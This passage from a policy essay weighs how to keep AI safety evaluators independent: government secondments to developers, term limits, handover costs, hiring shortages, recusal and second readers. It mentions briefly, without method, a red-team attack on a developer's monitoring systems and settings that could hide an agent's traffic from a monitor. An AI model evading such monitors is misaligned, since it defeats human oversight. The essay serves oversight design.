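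Resident nuclear inspectors and bank examiners are the closest precedents for this kind of posting, but they have legal powers that a secondee would lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't compel companies to share models and depends on developers' goodwill. If a secondee's harsh report offended a developer, AISI might lose both the posting and early access to that developer's models. That risk would give her superiors in London a reason to soften her findings, even if she had made no friends at the developer.

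### Who owns what a secondee finds

In an ordinary secondment, the host directs the work and usually keeps the results. That would be bad for an evaluator, because the developer could treat an unwelcome finding as an internal document and keep it unpublished. But a developer will hesitate to admit a government employee who can take anything she sees back to her ministry.

The two sides could divide the work by its purpose. The institute would own the secondee's conclusions about safety, and the developer would own anything she builds to help it, such as an improved monitor, which she must not judge later. The developer may ask the institute to remove secrets from a public report, but a named senior official at the institute receives a full copy, much as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The agreement should also state what happens if she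 finds something urgent or illegal, since it will be hard to negotiate calmly afterwards.

A secondee may also return sympathetic to the developer, even after a short posting. She should then spend about a year on other developers' models, and a colleague who stayed in the office should check her report against the evidence.

A secondee may also leave her employer to join the developer, which will have watched her work for months and can easily offer her more money. Since she has a job to return to, she depends less on pleasing her hosts than an internal auditor who expects to join management, but the higher pay is still a temptation. The developer could promise not to hire her for two years after the posting. This would restrict her less than a general cooling-off period, because she could still join any other company, but it would also protect less against bias. Patent examiners were lenient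 towards several firms that might hire them, and a secondee might similarly write a gentle report to appeal to the whole industry.

Even a six-month posting may be too short for a broad review. If a newcomer works at half speed for her first six months, the institute gets only three months' work from a six-month secondee. Secondees therefore suit narrow tasks that depend more on outside skill than on knowledge of the company. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems is a good model, particularly if two secondees go together and one has never worked for a developer.

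### Limited terms for safety decision roles

A term limit for the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release addresses her attachment to earlier verdicts. If her successor comes from elsewhere, it also addresses the outlook she has come to share with other senior people. It does not address her financial interest as a shareholder.

The closest evidence is that the Argentine loan officers, except the oldest, became more candid before a handover. But a bank wants a successor to report bad loans because finding them early limits its losses, whereas a developer that has already released a flawed model may be less keen to hear about it. The prospect of a successor will therefore worry the person now in the role only if the successor can report to someone outside management.

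At OpenAI, the head of preparedness has changed too often, so a rule there should set a minimum term as well as a maximum. A non-renewable four-year term seems a reasonable starting point, though no study supports that number in particular. It is about as long as the nuclear regulator normally expects a resident inspector to stay. The head and deputy could start their terms two years apart, with neither allowed to succeed the other. One of them would then always know the history, and each new head would come from outside the pair who made the last decisions.

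A minimum term gives little protection if the chief executive can end it early. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the firings as a sign that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A developer could give a board committee the power of removal and require it to record its reasons. A dismissed holder should still be able to send the committee a final report.

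The holder's term should end on a fixed date, even if she is in the middle of a review, because a company that releases a model every four months always has a review in progress. Her successor can shadow her on the last one. Before she leaves, the holder should write down every serious concern she considered and set aside, with her reasons. The successor can then test some of those decisions the way a new evaluator tests old cases.

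If she expects to run a product team next, she has the same reason to be lenient as an internal auditor on the way to a management job. The company could agree on her next post before she starts, and choose one outside the teams whose models she will judge. It should also avoid replacing her in the same year as several of her evaluators, since Christ and colleagues found that rotating internal auditors did less harm under consistent leadership.

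A limit on years in the post doesn't address ties that the holder formed earlier at the company. Appointing an outsider for every second term would address those ties better than a shorter limit would, if qualified outsiders exist.

### What each handover costs

The following sum is illustrative, because nobody has published data on how long a new AI evaluator takes to learn the job. Suppose a newcomer works at half her eventual output for six months and at full output after that. She loses half of half a year, which is a quarter of a person-year. If she also spends three months on the payroll beforehand, watching her predecessor and producing nothing of her own, each handover costs another quarter:

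share of the term lost = (0.25 + years of overlap) ÷ (years in the term)

| Length of term | Slow start only | Slow start and three months of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 50% |
| Two years | 12.5% | 25% |
| Three years | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Five years | 5% | 10% |

Most of the saving comes from avoiding very short terms. Without overlap, lengthening terms from one year to two saves 12.5% of the work, while lengthening them from three years to five saves only about 3%.

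A team of six on three-year terms loses two people each year, and the two handovers, with overlap, take up one person-year. The team therefore needs a seventh person to do the work of six. That adds about $490,000 a year in salary, based on the midpoint of the range in METR's advert.

Overlap between the departing and incoming evaluators is hard to justify by output alone. Three months of it takes a quarter of a person-year, so even if it completely removed the newcomer's slow start, the organisation would only break even. The main reason for overlap is to pass on knowledge whose loss would be serious, such as which setting can hide an agent's traffic from a monitor. If the departing evaluator has written such things down, a month may be enough.

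The result also depends heavily on the guess about how quickly a newcomer learns. If she improves steadily from half speed to full speed over the six months, instead of staying at half speed, the slow start loses only an eighth of a person-year. If she needs a whole year at half speed, it loses half a person-year, which is 25% of a two-year term without any overlap. Organisations that place evaluators inside developers could measure learning speed fairly easily by recording how long each newcomer takes to complete a standard set of tests.

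### Too few people

The calculation assumes that an organisation can hire more evaluators, which at present it often can't. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that METR would like to be many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the people. METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering up to $503,000 a year.

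METR's finances support this. It raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, enough to pay about 145 people $490,000 each for a year. That is four times its staff, although METR also has other expenses and may receive the money over several years. As a founder, Barnes has an interest in stressing how much more METR could do. But METR's top advertised salary rose from $503,000 to more than $578,000 within about a month, so it is plausibly having trouble hiring, even if the two figures are for different jobs.

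A time-out period makes the shortage worse. If evaluators must stay away from a developer for some years before they return, the number of trained people it needs is:

people needed = posts × (years in the term + years away) ÷ (years in the term)

A developer with six evaluator posts needs 12 people to fill them if each person serves for two years and then spends two years away. That is about a third of METR's staff. Two such developers need 24 people if they don't share evaluators. Having evaluators switch between the two developers every two years reduces the total to 12, but all 12 will know both companies' secrets.

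Developers could reduce the danger without forbidding the exchange by limiting evaluators' access. An evaluator who only studies logs of misbehaviour doesn't need to see the training methods that a rival would most like to copy. But with narrow access she also learns less about the company, and NPR's report on OpenAI's programme quotes critics who already consider the assessors' access too narrow. A developer worried about leaks will probably prefer to keep the same few trusted evaluators for as long as possible, which would create the familiarity that rotation is supposed to prevent.

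New organisations might eventually ease the shortage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the market for outside assessments as relatively new. For now, the institutes, the nonprofits and the developers largely recruit from the same pool, so when AISI lends someone to a developer or METR hires someone from AISI, the number of evaluators stays the same.

Strict rules could also shrink the pool by putting people off. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from industry too. Someone with that background might accept a rule against judging her old employer for two years, since she could still judge other developers. She would give up much more under a rule against joining *any* developer for two years after leaving the evaluator. METR can partly compensate for that with high pay, but AISI can't.

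The same rule could therefore have quite different effects on the two organisations. If AISI adopted a long waiting period for its evaluators and METR did not, AISI would offer them lower pay and fewer prospects than METR. An AI institute that set strict limits today might well relax them later to fill posts, as the nuclear regulator did.

### Recusal, disclosure and second readers

Some cheaper measures leave the evaluator where she is. For a team of six, their costs might compare with rotation as follows, again with illustrative figures:

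| Measure | Main route it addresses | Cost in work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year terms with overlap | Ties, outlook and old verdicts | One person-year every year | Needs replacements who may not exist |
| Recusal during job talks | Hope of a job | About two months of one person's work each time | She has to report the talks |
| Disclosure of job talks | Hope of a job, but only by warning readers | Almost none | She still wants the job |
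| A second reader for one day a week | Outlook and old verdicts | A fifth of a person-year every year | The reader depends on the file |

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It works well for conflicts that are clear and temporary, and job talks are usually both. An evaluator who starts discussing a job with Anthropic could switch to evaluating another developer's models the same week, so her two months would not be wasted.

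It works badly for familiarity, which builds up slowly and affects everyone. Disclosure is the usual fallback, and METR could make its disclosures more useful by also stating what the person with the conflict worked on and who checked that work.

A disclosure in the final report comes too late to reassign anyone. An evaluation organisation could require staff to report job talks as soon as they begin, as audit firms do, without waiting for AEF-1 to change. The developer could also promise to report any such talks, so that the rule doesn't depend entirely on the job seeker's honesty.

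A second reader without ties to the developer comes closest to providing the benefits of rotation without the loss of knowledge. She takes a sample of the evaluator's cases, rereads the logs and reaches her own conclusion. If she works one day a week for a team of six, that takes about 3% of the team's working time, compared with almost 17% for three-year terms with overlap. Unlike a successor, she can start immediately, and the evaluator she checks can still answer questions.

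METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report is a loose precedent, since outsiders checked conclusions that the company had already reached. METR relied on existing internal documents, and also on interviews and written answers to its questions that Anthropic provided for the review. The interviews and answers show how the company explained its case more than how it behaved day to day. A second reader should rely mostly on records that people made before they knew she would read them.

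The reviewer also needs someone other than the evaluator to tell when she disagrees. If her comments go only to the evaluator, they may settle disagreements informally, and within a year she will be a friend known for being accommodating. Her disagreements should go to the evaluator's managers in writing, and the published report should say how many there were and how many led to a change.

Government institutes could supply second readers more easily than secondees. An AISI specialist might spend a week in a secure room reading METR's file on a developer. She would have little time to make friends, and AISI would lose her for days instead of months. The developer would still have to agree, and if it is an American company, the White House might have to agree too.

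A second reader will eventually become familiar with the evaluators, if not with the developer, and will need replacing too. But she knows far fewer specifics than they do, so replacing her every year would lose little expertise.
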